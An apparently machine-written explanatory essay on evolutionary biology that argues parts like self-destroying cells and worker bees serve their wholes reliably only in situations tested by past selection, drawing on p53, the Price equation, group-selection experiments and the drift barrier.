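# Why parts need a selection history before they can serve a larger whole, and what rapid change does to that

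## What does it mean for a part to serve a larger whole?

Genes sit in cells, cells make up bodies, and in some species the bodies live in colonies so tightly organised that they act as a single organism, which biologists call a superorganism. At each level, the smaller unit (the part) often behaves in ways that benefit the larger one (the whole). A gland cell secretes a hormone it has no use for. A worker bee helps its colony survive by stinging an intruder, though the bee dies as a result.

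According to evolutionary theory, parts serve a whole because wholes whose parts responded well left more descendants than those whose parts responded badly. If parts behave well because of past selection, it seems that nobody can count on them to behave well in situations that did not arise during that selection. A rapidly changing environment would produce such situations faster than selection could weed out bad responses to them.

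### Natural selection and adaptation

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect survival or reproduction. Biologists call success in surviving and reproducing "fitness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a deer herd. Faster deer escape predators more often and so leave more offspring on average. Their offspring tend to be fast too, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations.

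The process fits into one line of algebra, which the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, sets out. Let *g* be the heritable part of some trait and *w* an individual's fitness relative to the average. In one generation, selection changes the population's average *g* by

Δ*g* = cov(*w*, *g*) = β(*w*, *g*) × var(*g*)

Here var(*g*) measures how much individuals differ in the trait, and β is how much relative fitness rises with each extra unit of it. Suppose the heritable part of a deer's top speed has a variance of 4 (km/h)², and each extra km/h raises relative fitness by 0.01. Selection then adds 0.04 km/h to the average top speed per generation. If either factor is zero, selection doesn't change the average. The variance is zero if all the deer are equally fast, and β may be zero where no predators hunt them.

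An adaptation is a trait that exists because past selection favoured it for its effects. Adaptations make organisms look designed to maximise their fitness. Gardner stresses that this apparent purpose does not imply perfection, since mutation and chance also shape populations. He takes the point from the theologian William Paley, who observed that even a broken watch shows design.

Some adaptations are much more elaborate than others. In peppered moths, selection only made an existing dark form more common in industrial regions. The beaks of Darwin's finches changed in accumulated steps until they fell outside the ancestral population's range of variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates these cases because some biologists reserve the word "adaptation" for the second. Both meet the definition used here, since both traits spread because of what they did.

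Few groups count as wholes with adaptations of their own. Gardner gives the example of the Portuguese man-of-war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of clonally related animals. Its members hardly differ genetically, so selection acts almost entirely on differences between colonies. The cells of a human body are in a similar position because they all descend from one fertilised egg. In most animal groups the members do differ genetically, and Gardner does not consider those groups superorganisms.

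### A cell that destroys itself

Radiation, chemicals and copying errors damage DNA, and a damaged cell that keeps dividing may start a tumour. Many damaged cells kill themselves through apoptosis, an orderly process in which the cell dismantles its own contents. Cells infected with a virus often do the same, which can cut short the virus's reproduction.

A cell's response to DNA damage depends heavily on p53, a protein made from the gene *TP53*. The 2024 survey *A comprehensive review of sensors of radiation‐induced damage* reports that p53 levels rise as early as ten minutes after irradiation. Depending on the type of cell, p53 then halts division, starts apoptosis or puts the cell into senescence, a state in which it lives on without dividing. According to the survey, immature immune cells from mice that lack p53 strongly resist death by radiation, yet they die about as readily as normal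 cells when given the steroid drug dexamethasone. The cells can still die, but without p53 they have lost the link between DNA damage and death.

The cell has a cue and a threshold, but nothing in this machinery represents the body's welfare. The cell doesn't estimate the animal's risk of cancer or count how many other cells are in the same state. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, made the general point with the example of the eye, which has a functional wisdom that none of its cells or genes was ever aware of.

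A cell that kills itself leaves no daughter cells, so competition among the cells of one body cannot explain why it does so. But the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. If bodies whose damaged cells killed themselves avoided cancer for longer and had more young, the genes for this behavior would have spread through those young.

Elephants provide some evidence that selection among bodies can set the threshold. A large animal has more cells in which a tumour could start, yet large species do not get more cancer than small ones, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that the African elephant has one ordinary *TP53* gene and 19 additional copies, several of them active. According to the commentary *How elephants beat cancer*, elephant cells began apoptosis at lower levels of DNA damage than the cells of other mammals,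 and they needed the extra copies to do so. Mouse cells became more sensitive when the researchers added those copies. The copies multiplied within about the last 40 million years, as the elephants' ancestors grew larger. Sulak and colleagues estimate that the extinct American mastodon had 3 to 8 extra copies and that the Asian elephant has 12 to 17.

The experiments show well enough what the copies do, but why they spread is less certain. The link between the number of copies and body size is a correlation within a single lineage, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023) leaves open the possibility that the number grew by chance.

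### Three meanings of "optimising for the whole"

Saying that the dying cell "optimises for" the body can mean three things, which are easy to confuse as long as circumstances stay the same.

A part can serve a larger whole in the sense that its effects happen to help. Suppose radiation burns a cell so badly that it bursts. This rids the body of a damaged genome and may leave it better off, but past benefits to bodies don't explain why the cell burst.

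Serving a larger whole can mean that the part has a response that exists because it helped. Apoptosis under the control of p53 is an example, if the usual evolutionary account is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction that philosophers draw between two accounts of biological function. On one account, a component's function is what it now contributes to the system around it. On the other, the historical account, its function is the past effects that explain why the component is there. The bursting has no function on the historical account, even if it turns out to be useful.

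Serving a larger whole can also mean that the part represents the whole's goal and chooses means to reach it. A surgeon who cuts out a tumour is trying to make the patient healthy. If she learns that the patient would not survive the operation, she looks for another treatment.

The bursting cell, the self-destroying cell and the surgeon may all rid a body of the same danger. If removing the cells became the greater danger, the surgeon would stop, but the self-destroying cell would carry on, because its response depends only on the cue and the threshold. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, explain that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to the specific situation it is in. The argument about change concerns parts that serve their wholes through evolved responses like this one.

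### Conflict failure and coverage failure

A part can harm its whole because selection among the parts favours doing so. This is conflict failure, and cancer is the clearest case. A cell that keeps dividing despite the signal to die leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours, so its lineage spreads inside the body until the body dies. Campbell (1975) described the same problem in groups of animals in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, reasoning that if some members risk their lives for the group, the cowards share the benefit without taking the risk and leave more offspring. A cowardly soldier termite gains no such advantage, because soldier termites are sterile.

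A part can also harm its whole without gaining anything. In coverage failure, a part with no conflicting interest does damage because selection never tested its response in the situation at hand. The self-destroying cell may be an example. A high dose of radiation to the whole body damages an enormous number of blood-forming cells at once. They die, as they would if the damage were scattered, and the animal can then die from a lack of blood cells. *A comprehensive review of sensors of radiation‐induced damage* reports that mice without p53 survive such exposure better than normal mice at doses below 10 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), and a drug that blocks p53 gave similar results in normal mice at 6 to 9 gray. Conflict cannot explain these deaths, because the cells gain nothing by dying and the body would have done better if fewer of them had died.

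Still, this is probably a case of coverage failure, but that is unproven. It assumes that whole-body doses of this size were too rare in the history of mammals to shape the response. That is plausible, since people now meet them mainly through nuclear accidents, weapons and medical treatment, but the experiments did not test it. The deaths might instead result from a compromise, because p53 does different things in different tissues. In the gut it protects against radiation injury, according to *Isorhamnetin Promotes 53BP1 Recruitment through the Enhancement of ATM Phosphorylation* (2021). Its long-term effects are also mixed. *Temporary Knockdown of p53 During Focal Limb Irradiation* (2023) found that lowering p53 while a limb received radiation led to more sarcomas, which are cancers of connective tissue. But in *Acute DNA damage activates the tumour suppressor p53 to promote radiation-induced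 lymphoma*, Lee and colleagues (2015) protected the blood-forming system of mice by lowering p53 for a time, and traced later lymphomas partly to the p53 response itself. A response with so many consequences could be the best available overall and still kill the animal in some circumstances, even ones that were part of its selection history.

Conflict failure and coverage failure need different remedies. Removing competition among the parts, as sterility does among termite soldiers, addresses conflict failure but not coverage failure, which can occur even when no part works against the whole.

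### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument comes to six steps. Each of them raises a question that needs separate treatment.

1. To serve its whole reliably, a part has to respond well across the situations that arise. How demanding this is depends on what parts do in situations that selection never tested. If their responses there are mostly harmless, a whole can live with the gaps.
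2. Good responses do not arise reliably by chance. A cell could react to broken DNA in a great many ways, and few of them would help the body. But chance and natural selection may not be the only candidates, so it matters whether understanding or deliberate testing can replace a selection history.
3. Selection among wholes supplies good responses. Here one has to ask why selection must act on the whole and not only on its parts.
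4. Selection supplies them only for tested situations, meaning those that occurred often enough, and mattered enough, to shape the response. Gardner's formula gives a first reason. If a situation never occurs, differences in how individuals would respond to it cannot affect their fitness, so the slope β is zero. Two questions bear on this step: why selection has to test responses in particular situations at all, and whether it can prepare parts for situations it has never tested, for instance by favouring an ability to learn.
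5. A fast-changing environment brings untested situations sooner than selection can test them. This is a claim about rates, and it calls for an estimate of how fast an environment can change before selection falls behind.
6. So in a fast-changing environment parts no longer serve their wholes reliably. If this follows for cells and bees, there remains the question whether it also holds for firms, cultures and humanity as a whole.

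An untested response may still turn out well by chance, but if the argument is right, no one can count on it.

The argument also has a gap. Even if selection supplies good responses and chance does not, something else might supply them too. The surgeon did not need ancestors who removed tumours. This gap matters little for a cell, which cannot reason about the body's welfare, but it matters much more for a person in a society, and much of the dispute over the argument is about that case.

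### Where the argument comes from

The six steps seem to have no single author. They combine older claims, some of them familiar to evolutionary biologists. According to *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, the idea that adaptation above the level of the individual requires special conditions became widely accepted only after George C. Williams's 1966 book. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides held that whenever organisms behave more adaptively than chance would explain, they do so because of adaptations produced by past selection.

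The closest early statement of the whole argument is a paper Campbell gave at a 1974 symposium on the economist Robert Heilbroner's pessimism about the human future. Writing about human societies and their customs, Campbell argued that adaptation is always "wisdom about past environments" and that natural selection needs consistent pressure over long periods on a large population of units. Modern nations meet none of these conditions well. Their circumstances may change too fast for consistent pressure, each innovation alters the conditions that determine whether it succeeds, and there are too few nations for selection to sort among. He thought selection was much more likely to improve neighbourhood laundries than national economies.

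Campbell also offered a possible example of a part whose loyalty had become dangerous, the citizen ready to die for his country. He believed that social evolution had produced this readiness because it once helped groups survive, and that modern weapons had turned it into a threat to everyone. This closely resembles coverage failure, though he did not separate it from conflict failure as a general type. His main theme was the conflict between selfish individuals and their societies. His conclusion was also milder than step 6. He thought evolution neither guaranteed progress nor automatically justified pessimism, and he put his hope in planning and computer simulation as imperfect substitutes for selection.

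The point about speed appears briefly in the comments on Phil Goetz's post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity* on the forum LessWrong. Goetz had argued that genetically similar organisms cooperate more, and that anyone designing a future population must therefore decide how much its members should differ. One reader complained that he had confused maximising fitness with carrying out evolved adaptations. When Goetz asked what the distinction was, a commenter replied that the two differ more when the environment changes faster or when adaptations spread more slowly. Goetz answered that this was not relevant to his post. Elsewhere in the thread, another reader remarked that his T-cells, a type of immune cell, routinely sacrifice themselves for his benefit, but nobody asked how a faster-changing environment would affect them.

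## Why must selection act on the whole and not only on its parts?

A herd of deer may escape its predators simply because every deer in it runs fast. George C. Williams used this case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) to distinguish a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. In a herd of fleet deer, each animal is fast because its faster ancestors left more young, and the speed of the herd is a by-product. A fleet herd of deer would have a trait that exists because herds with it did better than herds without it. For example, if some deer went hungry because they stood guard while the others fed, selection for fast runners could not explain their behaviour.

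Williams objected that biologists of his time often treated a trait's benefit to the group as evidence that it had evolved for the group's good. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, for example, had proposed in 1962 that animals limit their breeding so that their population doesn't exhaust its food. But an animal that bred freely would share the same food supply and leave more young than its restrained neighbours. Restraint would therefore disappear unless overbreeding populations died out fast enough to offset this advantage.

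In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson discuss two more of Williams's examples. Worms improve the soil, but the worm's gut evolved because it feeds the worm. A flying fish has to return to the water to live, but it falls because it has mass, and there were never weightless fish for selection to eliminate. Sober and Wilson disagree with Williams about group selection, but they accept the rule behind his examples, which they call Williams's Principle: adaptation at a level requires selection at that level.

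The rule gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. Suppose groups with many altruists outbreed other groups, but selfish individuals outbreed altruists within every group by so much that altruism dies out. Selection between groups has taken place, yet Sober and Wilson point out that it would be absurd to call the resulting selfishness a group adaptation.

By-products can be very useful to a whole, but the whole cannot rely on them. Worms improve the soil only as long as the way they feed happens to be good for it. If worms came across a food they could reach only by ruining the soil, selection among worms would favour eating it, and no selection among patches of soil would oppose the change.

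### The two-level Price equation

Gardner's formula, Δ*g* = cov(*w*, *g*), treats the population as a single pool. In 1972 the population geneticist George Price divided the change into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), write the result for groups of equal size as

Δ*p* = cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E[cov(*wᵢⱼ*, *pᵢⱼ*)]

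Here *i* labels a group and *j* labels a member of it. The heritable value of the trait in one individual is *pᵢⱼ*, and *pᵢ* is the group average. An individual's expected number of surviving offspring is *wᵢⱼ*, scaled so that the population average is 1, and *wᵢ* is the group average. The term cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) measures whether groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The covariance inside the brackets measures whether individuals with more of the trait have more offspring than their groupmates, and E averages this covariance over all the groups.

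In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 individuals each. Helpers make up 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Each individual would leave one offspring if nobody helped. Helping reduces an individual's own offspring by 0.1, and every member of a group, helper or not, gains 0.5 offspring times the share of helpers in that group. Offspring are the same type as their parents, who die after reproducing.

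In group A everyone gains 0.375, so helpers leave 1.275 offspring each and the others leave 1.375. The next generation has 130 members, about 73.6% of them helpers. In group B everyone gains 0.125, so helpers leave 1.025 offspring each and the others leave 1.125. The next generation has 110 members, about 23.3% of them helpers. The share of helpers has fallen within each group, but across the two groups together it has risen from 50% to about 50.5% (121.25 of 240 individuals).

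Helpers gained overall because group A, where most of them lived, grew more than group B. In the Price equation, the difference between the groups adds 2.1 percentage points to the helpers' share, and competition inside the groups subtracts 1.6. The balance depends heavily on how the helpers are distributed. In each row of the table below, the same 100 helpers live among the same 200 individuals.

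| Helpers in the two groups | Change from selection between groups | Change from selection within groups | Helpers overall after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −2.1 points | 47.9% |
| 70% and 30% | +1.3 points | −1.8 points | 49.6% |
| 75% and 25% | +2.1 points | −1.6 points | 50.5% |
| 100% and 0% | +8.3 points | 0 | 58.3% |

When the groups are identical, helping benefits them as much as in the other rows, but it still declines because no group gains an advantage over another from its helpers. With these costs and benefits, helping spreads only if the between-group variance in the share of helpers is more than a quarter of the average within-group variance.

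The gain in the 75% and 25% case is also temporary if the groups never mix. The helpers' share keeps falling inside both groups, and repeating the calculation shows their overall share peaking at about 52.3% after six generations, then falling towards zero. Helping lasts only if something keeps producing groups that differ from one another. Animals do this by growing each body from a single fertilised egg, so the genetic differences lie between bodies, as in the last row of the table, apart from the new mutations that make cancer possible.

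If one herd of Williams's deer happened to contain mostly fast animals and another mostly slow ones, the equation's term for selection between groups would be positive, even though each deer's survival depended only on its own speed. Sober and Wilson, who discuss the same problem with zebras, count individuals as a group for a given trait only if they affect one another's fitness through that trait. Zebras that run for themselves are therefore not a group with respect to running speed, however closely they live together. To show that selection acts on a whole, one has to know how its parts affect one another as well as the value of the term.

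### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Selection between groups can make a trait spread without turning the groups into anything like organisms. Gardner and Grafen asked what more that would take. They imagined each group as an agent that chooses its characteristics to have as many offspring as possible, then checked whether this correctly predicted how gene frequencies change.

They used six tests. If every group is already doing as well as possible, no gene should change in frequency and no rare new variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall short by the same amount, gene frequencies should still stay constant, but some new variant should be able to spread. If groups differ in how well they do, the change in each gene's frequency should equal the gene's covariance with group success. And if no gene is changing in frequency and no new variant could spread, every group should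 be doing as well as possible.

Groups of genetically identical members pass all six tests and are mathematically no different from an individual organism. Groups whose members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success pass four of the six. These groups can remain short of the optimum because an improvement may require several new variants in the same group, and rare variants may not end up together. Groups whose members differ genetically and compete to reproduce pass none of the tests.

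No real group is free of internal competition, so Gardner and Grafen suggest treating a group as an adapted unit when that competition is too weak to matter much. Their example is the honeybee colony. Worker honeybees can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy most of these eggs, a behaviour known as worker policing. Because workers gain so little by laying, most features of the colony make sense as ways of increasing the colony's reproduction.

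Gardner and Grafen argue that policing is a cause of group adaptation and cannot be an example of it, because a colony becomes an adapted unit only once something has suppressed the competition inside it. They explain policing through the interests of individual workers, who may gain by favouring some relatives' eggs over others.

Sober and Wilson reply that this confuses a process with its product. Selection between groups can operate long before any group resembles an organism. If punishing cheats leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the group, punishment can spread because groups with punishers do better. Once nearly everyone punishes, punishment is a group adaptation by their definition. They also think that Gardner and Grafen are too strict in requiring that groups have no internal competition, since altruism can become nearly universal despite some selection against it within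 groups.

An individual's inclusive fitness counts its effects on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, with each effect weighted by how closely related they are. Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals evolve to maximise this quantity whatever the balance between selection within and between groups. Sober and Wilson also object that altruism would then be an adaptation of the individual even in a population of uniform groups, where all the selection is between groups, which would break Williams's rule.

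Much of this dispute is about what to call things. Both sides accept Price's division of selection and agree that a group cannot have adaptations of its own without selection between groups. They differ over how much internal competition a group can contain and still count as adapted. The stricter standard is more useful for judging whether parts serve their whole reliably, because it picks out the wholes in which conflict failure has practically disappeared. The six tests don't address coverage failure. In Gardner and Grafen's model, a group's success depends only on its own characteristics, and the rule connecting the two never changes, so the tests leave out what happens to a well-adapted group when its circumstances change.

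### Queens and workers

The 2009 model treats all members of a group as interchangeable, but in the insect colonies that biologists first called superorganisms, a queen reproduces and workers do not. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the model to colonies with one queen and any number of sterile workers.

Since only the queen has offspring, there is no selection within the colony, even if the workers differ genetically. Twyman and Gardner considered colonies whose traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both. All six tests hold in each case. But when the workers' genes matter, selection can improve the workers' contribution only if they are related to the queen. Suppose a gene makes workers guard the nest better, so the queen has more offspring. If the queen doesn't carry the gene, none of those offspring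 inherit it, and the next generation of workers guards no better than the last.

A whole therefore improves only if it prospers when its parts behave well and its success increases the number of copies of whatever made them behave well. The relatedness can be low, as long as it isn't zero. Twyman and Gardner think this helps explain why queens in many species came to mate with several males once worker sterility had evolved, even though multiple mating made the workers less closely related. A queen that stores more sperm can produce a larger workforce.

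The proof also covers the cells of a body, which resemble sterile workers, but it applies to few real insects. According to Twyman and Gardner, colonies in which a single queen does all the reproducing are known only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs or several queens share a nest. Adding either to the model brings back selection inside the colony, and all six tests fail. Even sterile workers can have conflicting interests with the queen over how many males and females the colony raises, because in ants, bees and wasps a worker is often more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers, whereas the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters.

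### Selecting whole groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can impose selection on groups by choosing which ones found new groups. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, did this with flour beetles. He started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another from the populations with the fewest. He also kept control populations without selecting among them, to see what selection among the beetles within each population would do by itself.

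*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls had shrunk from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection within populations. Selecting for large populations therefore mostly prevented a collapse that competition among the beetles would otherwise have caused, and did not make the populations larger than they had been at the start.

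Selection on groups does not always make groups flourish. When Wade used the same method to select for low numbers, he got populations that could barely maintain themselves. He counted only adults, so it made no difference whether the beetles laid fewer eggs, developed more slowly or ate their young, which flour beetles readily do. A beetle that ate its neighbours' eggs in this treatment would be serving its group in the historical sense, because groups with few adults were the ones that had descendants.

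Selection can act on wholes that are even less like organisms. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes experiments in which Swenson and colleagues selected entire ecosystems. They obtained soils that supported more plant growth, and they obtained bodies of water with a pH that the experimenters had chosen, which need not have been good for the organisms living in the water.

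In an experiment reported in 1996, the poultry geneticist William Muir applied group selection to laying hens. Hens that share a crowded cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and the hen that lays the most eggs may do so by harming her cagemates. Breeding from the best individual layers can therefore produce more aggressive hens. Muir housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, and annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed.

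The size of the improvement fits the Price equation. Muir caged sisters and half-sisters together, so the cages differed from one another more than cages of randomly mixed hens would have. This allowed selection between cages to have a larger effect. But his unselected control hens lived one to a cage, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in mortality came from selection and how much from other changes in the shared cages between generations.

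Many other experiments have had similar results. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a history sympathetic to the idea, reports that the biologist Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that group selection was effective in every one. These experiments show that group selection can work, and quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how often it matters in nature, because the experimenter decides how strongly to select, how to form the groups and when to replace them.

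In nature, wholes are selected by how many descendant wholes they leave, not by a criterion that someone chooses. Success by this measure can differ from a whole's health, its lifespan or the welfare of its members. A bee colony shaped by selection among colonies will be good at producing new colonies, and its other strengths will tend to be ones that once helped it do so.

### Can parts become organised before the whole is a unit of selection?

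Williams's rule makes the origin of wholes puzzling. Selection can act on bodies only if they already reproduce as units and pass on their differences. But many of the traits that make a body a unit, such as growth from a single cell and the suppression of competition among its cells, look like adaptations themselves. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because complex adaptations of the whole seem to need selection on wholes, which seems to need some of those adaptations to exist already.

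In one proposed solution, known as ecological scaffolding, the surroundings first divide the parts into groups. Microbes might form separate mats around the stems of water reeds, for example. If a mat dies and microbes from another mat take over the empty stem, this is already a crude form of selection between mats. The microbes may then evolve traits that hold each mat together, and the groups can persist without the reeds. This account is consistent with Williams's rule, since selection between groups comes before adaptations of the group. However, it requires suitable surroundings, which the parts have only by luck.

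Watson and colleagues argue for a more radical alternative, that selection on the parts alone can organise the relationships between them, much as a neural network learns. In Hebbian learning, a simple rule for neural networks, the connection between two units grows stronger when they are active together. The network receives no signal about its overall performance. Yet if it is repeatedly disturbed and left to settle, its connections change so that it is more likely to return to states it has settled in before, or to reach other states that share the same patterns. Some of those other states are better than any it had previously reached.

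Species in an ecological community can also behave this way if their effects on one another are heritable. Watson and colleagues describe a computer model by Power (2019) in which the abundances of different species represent the numbers in a Sudoku puzzle. Two species compete strongly if the numbers they represent would together break a rule, such as two sixes in the same row. At first the community settled into poor solutions that broke many rules. Power then repeatedly disturbed the community and let each species' relations with the others evolve, with selection acting only on individuals. Under suitable conditions, the community often came to solve puzzles that people find very difficult.

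The Sudoku community challenges the claim that only selection on wholes can make parts work well together. The model did not select one community over another, yet the organisation did not appear by luck. But Power made the competition between species match the rules of the puzzle, so the species were in little conflict when the puzzle was solved, and each could move towards that state while pursuing its own success. The model shows that parts can find arrangements that suit most of them, but not that they will make sacrifices for a whole whose interests differ from their own.

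Watson and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models has yet produced a new kind of individual. The Sudoku community does not reproduce as a unit, and its members still reproduce individually. Watson and colleagues suspect that the models lack a particular kind of dependence among the parts. For example, a pair of cells might do well only if one cell reproduces and the other does the work of staying alive. The better role for each cell then depends on what its partner is doing, so selection can favour pairs with the right combination without simply favouring one type of cell. They propose that new individuals arise when parts adjust to one another in this way and the combination comes to control which of them reproduce. The networks of relationships in their existing evolutionary models of communities are too simple for this.

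Step 3 of the argument therefore needs to be narrower. Parts selected together over many rounds can become well coordinated without selection on the whole, as long as coordination also benefits the parts. But a worker bee that dies after stinging and a damaged cell that kills itself gain no offspring of their own by doing so. Only selection on colonies and bodies could have spread their behaviour.

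## Why does selection have to test responses in particular situations?

Selection among colonies can make worker bees readier to sting, but only through colonies that intruders attack. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that selection builds mechanisms over many generations, such as a liking for salt, and that these mechanisms then produce behaviour from whatever the senses supply. They therefore describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". If a woman salts her eggs, they would ask what mechanism makes her like salt and how it met her ancestors' need for salt when salt was harder to get, rather than how the salt increases her fitness. On their account, selection doesn't give bees a general aim of helping their colony, which might have guided them in situations that no bee had ever met.

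The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with taste buds. Human ancestors often ran short of calories, and those who liked sugar and fat ate more of both and left more children. In rich countries calories are now plentiful, but ice cream tastes as good as ever. If taste buds adjusted to promote fitness, lettuce would start to taste delicious to someone who had eaten too many cheeseburgers.

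Evolved mechanisms often depend on a cue that used to accompany what mattered. *The Past Explains the Present* gives the example of incest avoidance. People seem to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with, who in the past were usually their brothers and sisters. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism still responded to shared childhood, even though the children were not relatives.

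Some of Yudkowsky's readers object that the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness confuses two levels of description. The chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions, and by doing so looks for moves that improve its position. They argue that organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, an animal in a strange environment merely has expectations that no longer match its surroundings.

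The two descriptions can both be true, as the objection says, and Tooby and Cosmides insist on distinguishing the evolutionary process from the mechanisms it produces. But Deep Blue calculates a score for each position it considers, including positions that have never come up before, while a taste bud doesn't calculate fitness at all. To say that it "expects" calories to be scarce only means that calories were scarce when selection shaped it. The two descriptions therefore lead to the same predictions in situations that selection has tested, but can lead to different ones elsewhere.

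Tooby and Cosmides go further and claim that probably no computational system could have maximising fitness as its goal. The argument about parts and wholes needs only the weaker claim that cells and bees have no such goal.

### How strongly selection acts on one response

A part's behaviour can be treated as a rule that assigns a response to each situation the part can distinguish. Suppose a gene changes the response in one situation and leaves the rest of the rule alone. The new response affects only those wholes that meet the situation, so its average advantage is roughly

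*s* = *f* × *e*

Here *f* is the share of wholes that meet the situation during their lives, and *e* is the proportion by which the new response raises the fitness of those that do. If one colony in 100 meets a certain parasite, and a better response raises that colony's fitness by 10%, the average advantage across all colonies is 0.1%.

Tooby and Cosmides call the environment that an adaptation fits its environment of evolutionary adaptedness. They define it as a statistical composite of past conditions, using the same two weights, how often each condition occurred and how much it affected fitness. It isn't a particular place or period, and it differs from one adaptation to another.

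A small advantage may not be enough for a gene to spread, because chance also changes how common it is. Some carriers die in accidents and others happen to have large families. Biologists call these random changes in frequency genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, where chance events are less likely to average out. Biologists measure its strength by the effective population size, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one.

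Suppose half of an effective population of 10,000 wholes has the better response to the parasite. In one generation, drift typically moves that share up or down by half a percentage point, which is 20 times the 0.025 points that an advantage of 0.001 adds. But random changes partly cancel out over time, while selection keeps raising the share. After about 400 generations, each will have moved the share by around 10 points, and from then on selection has the larger effect.

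If the better response raised fitness by only 0.1% when the parasite appears, selection would need about four million generations to match the effect of drift. Drift would eliminate one of the two responses long before then, usually within a few tens of thousands of generations.

In general, selection outweighs chance only if *N*ₑ × *f* × *e* is well above one. *GTDrift*, a resource on genetic drift in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), gives the usual form of this rule, in which a gene variant behaves as if it had no effect on fitness when *N*ₑ × *s* is between −1 and 1. Biologists call this limit on selection the drift barrier.

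The population geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a single new variant eventually takes over a population. The table applies it to a population of 10,000 wholes, each carrying one copy of the gene, where one whole in 100 meets the situation. The last two columns compare the new variant's chances with those of a variant that makes no difference.

| Effect on fitness when the situation arises | *N*ₑ × *f* × *e* | A better response takes over | An equally large change for the worse takes over |
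|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 times as often | almost never |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 times as often | 0.31 times as often |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 times as often | 0.9 times as often |

In the bottom row, a harmful response is nearly as likely to take over as a helpful one. Even in the top row, a single new mutation that produces the better response has only about a 0.2% chance of taking over, because most new variants disappear while still rare. The same mutation usually has to arise many times before it spreads.

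Selection among wholes is limited by the number of wholes, however many parts they contain. Ten thousand honeybee colonies may hold 300 million workers, but selection among colonies acts on at most 10,000 units. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on natural selection and agency, points out that wholes also reproduce more slowly than their parts, which further weakens selection on them.

According to the post, this can also let conflict between parts and wholes persist. Suppose a million parts make up 10,000 wholes, and a variant benefits the part that carries it exactly as much as it harms the whole. If the benefit is between one in a million and one in 10,000, it is large enough for selection among the parts to favour the variant, but the harm is too small for selection among the wholes to remove it.

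Comparisons between species offer some support for the drift barrier. According to *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate over selection's role in molecular evolution, DNA sequences that regulate genes have changed little in rodents but decayed quickly in primates, which have smaller effective populations. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report that mutation rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled eukaryotes than in vertebrates, whose effective populations are much smaller. The theory predicts this difference if most mutations are harmful and selection can reduce the mutation rate only as far as drift allows. They are less sure that the drift barrier explains differences among mammals, whose effective populations vary less.

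### Genes that amoebae seldom use

Van Dyken and Wade (2010) worked out in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression* that when everyone carries a gene but only a fraction of individuals use it, selection on the gene weakens as that fraction falls. Harmful mutations then build up in the gene, and beneficial ones spread less easily.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* makes a good test case because its cells only occasionally form a whole. The amoebae live alone in the soil and reproduce for many generations while food lasts. When they starve, they gather into a multicellular slug, which turns into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and the stalk helps the spores disperse.

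de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, compared the genomes of 67 wild strains. They identified 1,650 genes that are active almost exclusively in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did, and more of them were broken. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short. Random sets of the same number of genes usually contained between 46 and 72 such cases. Twelve of the social genes were wholly or partly missing in some strain, compared with 2 to 10 in the random sets.

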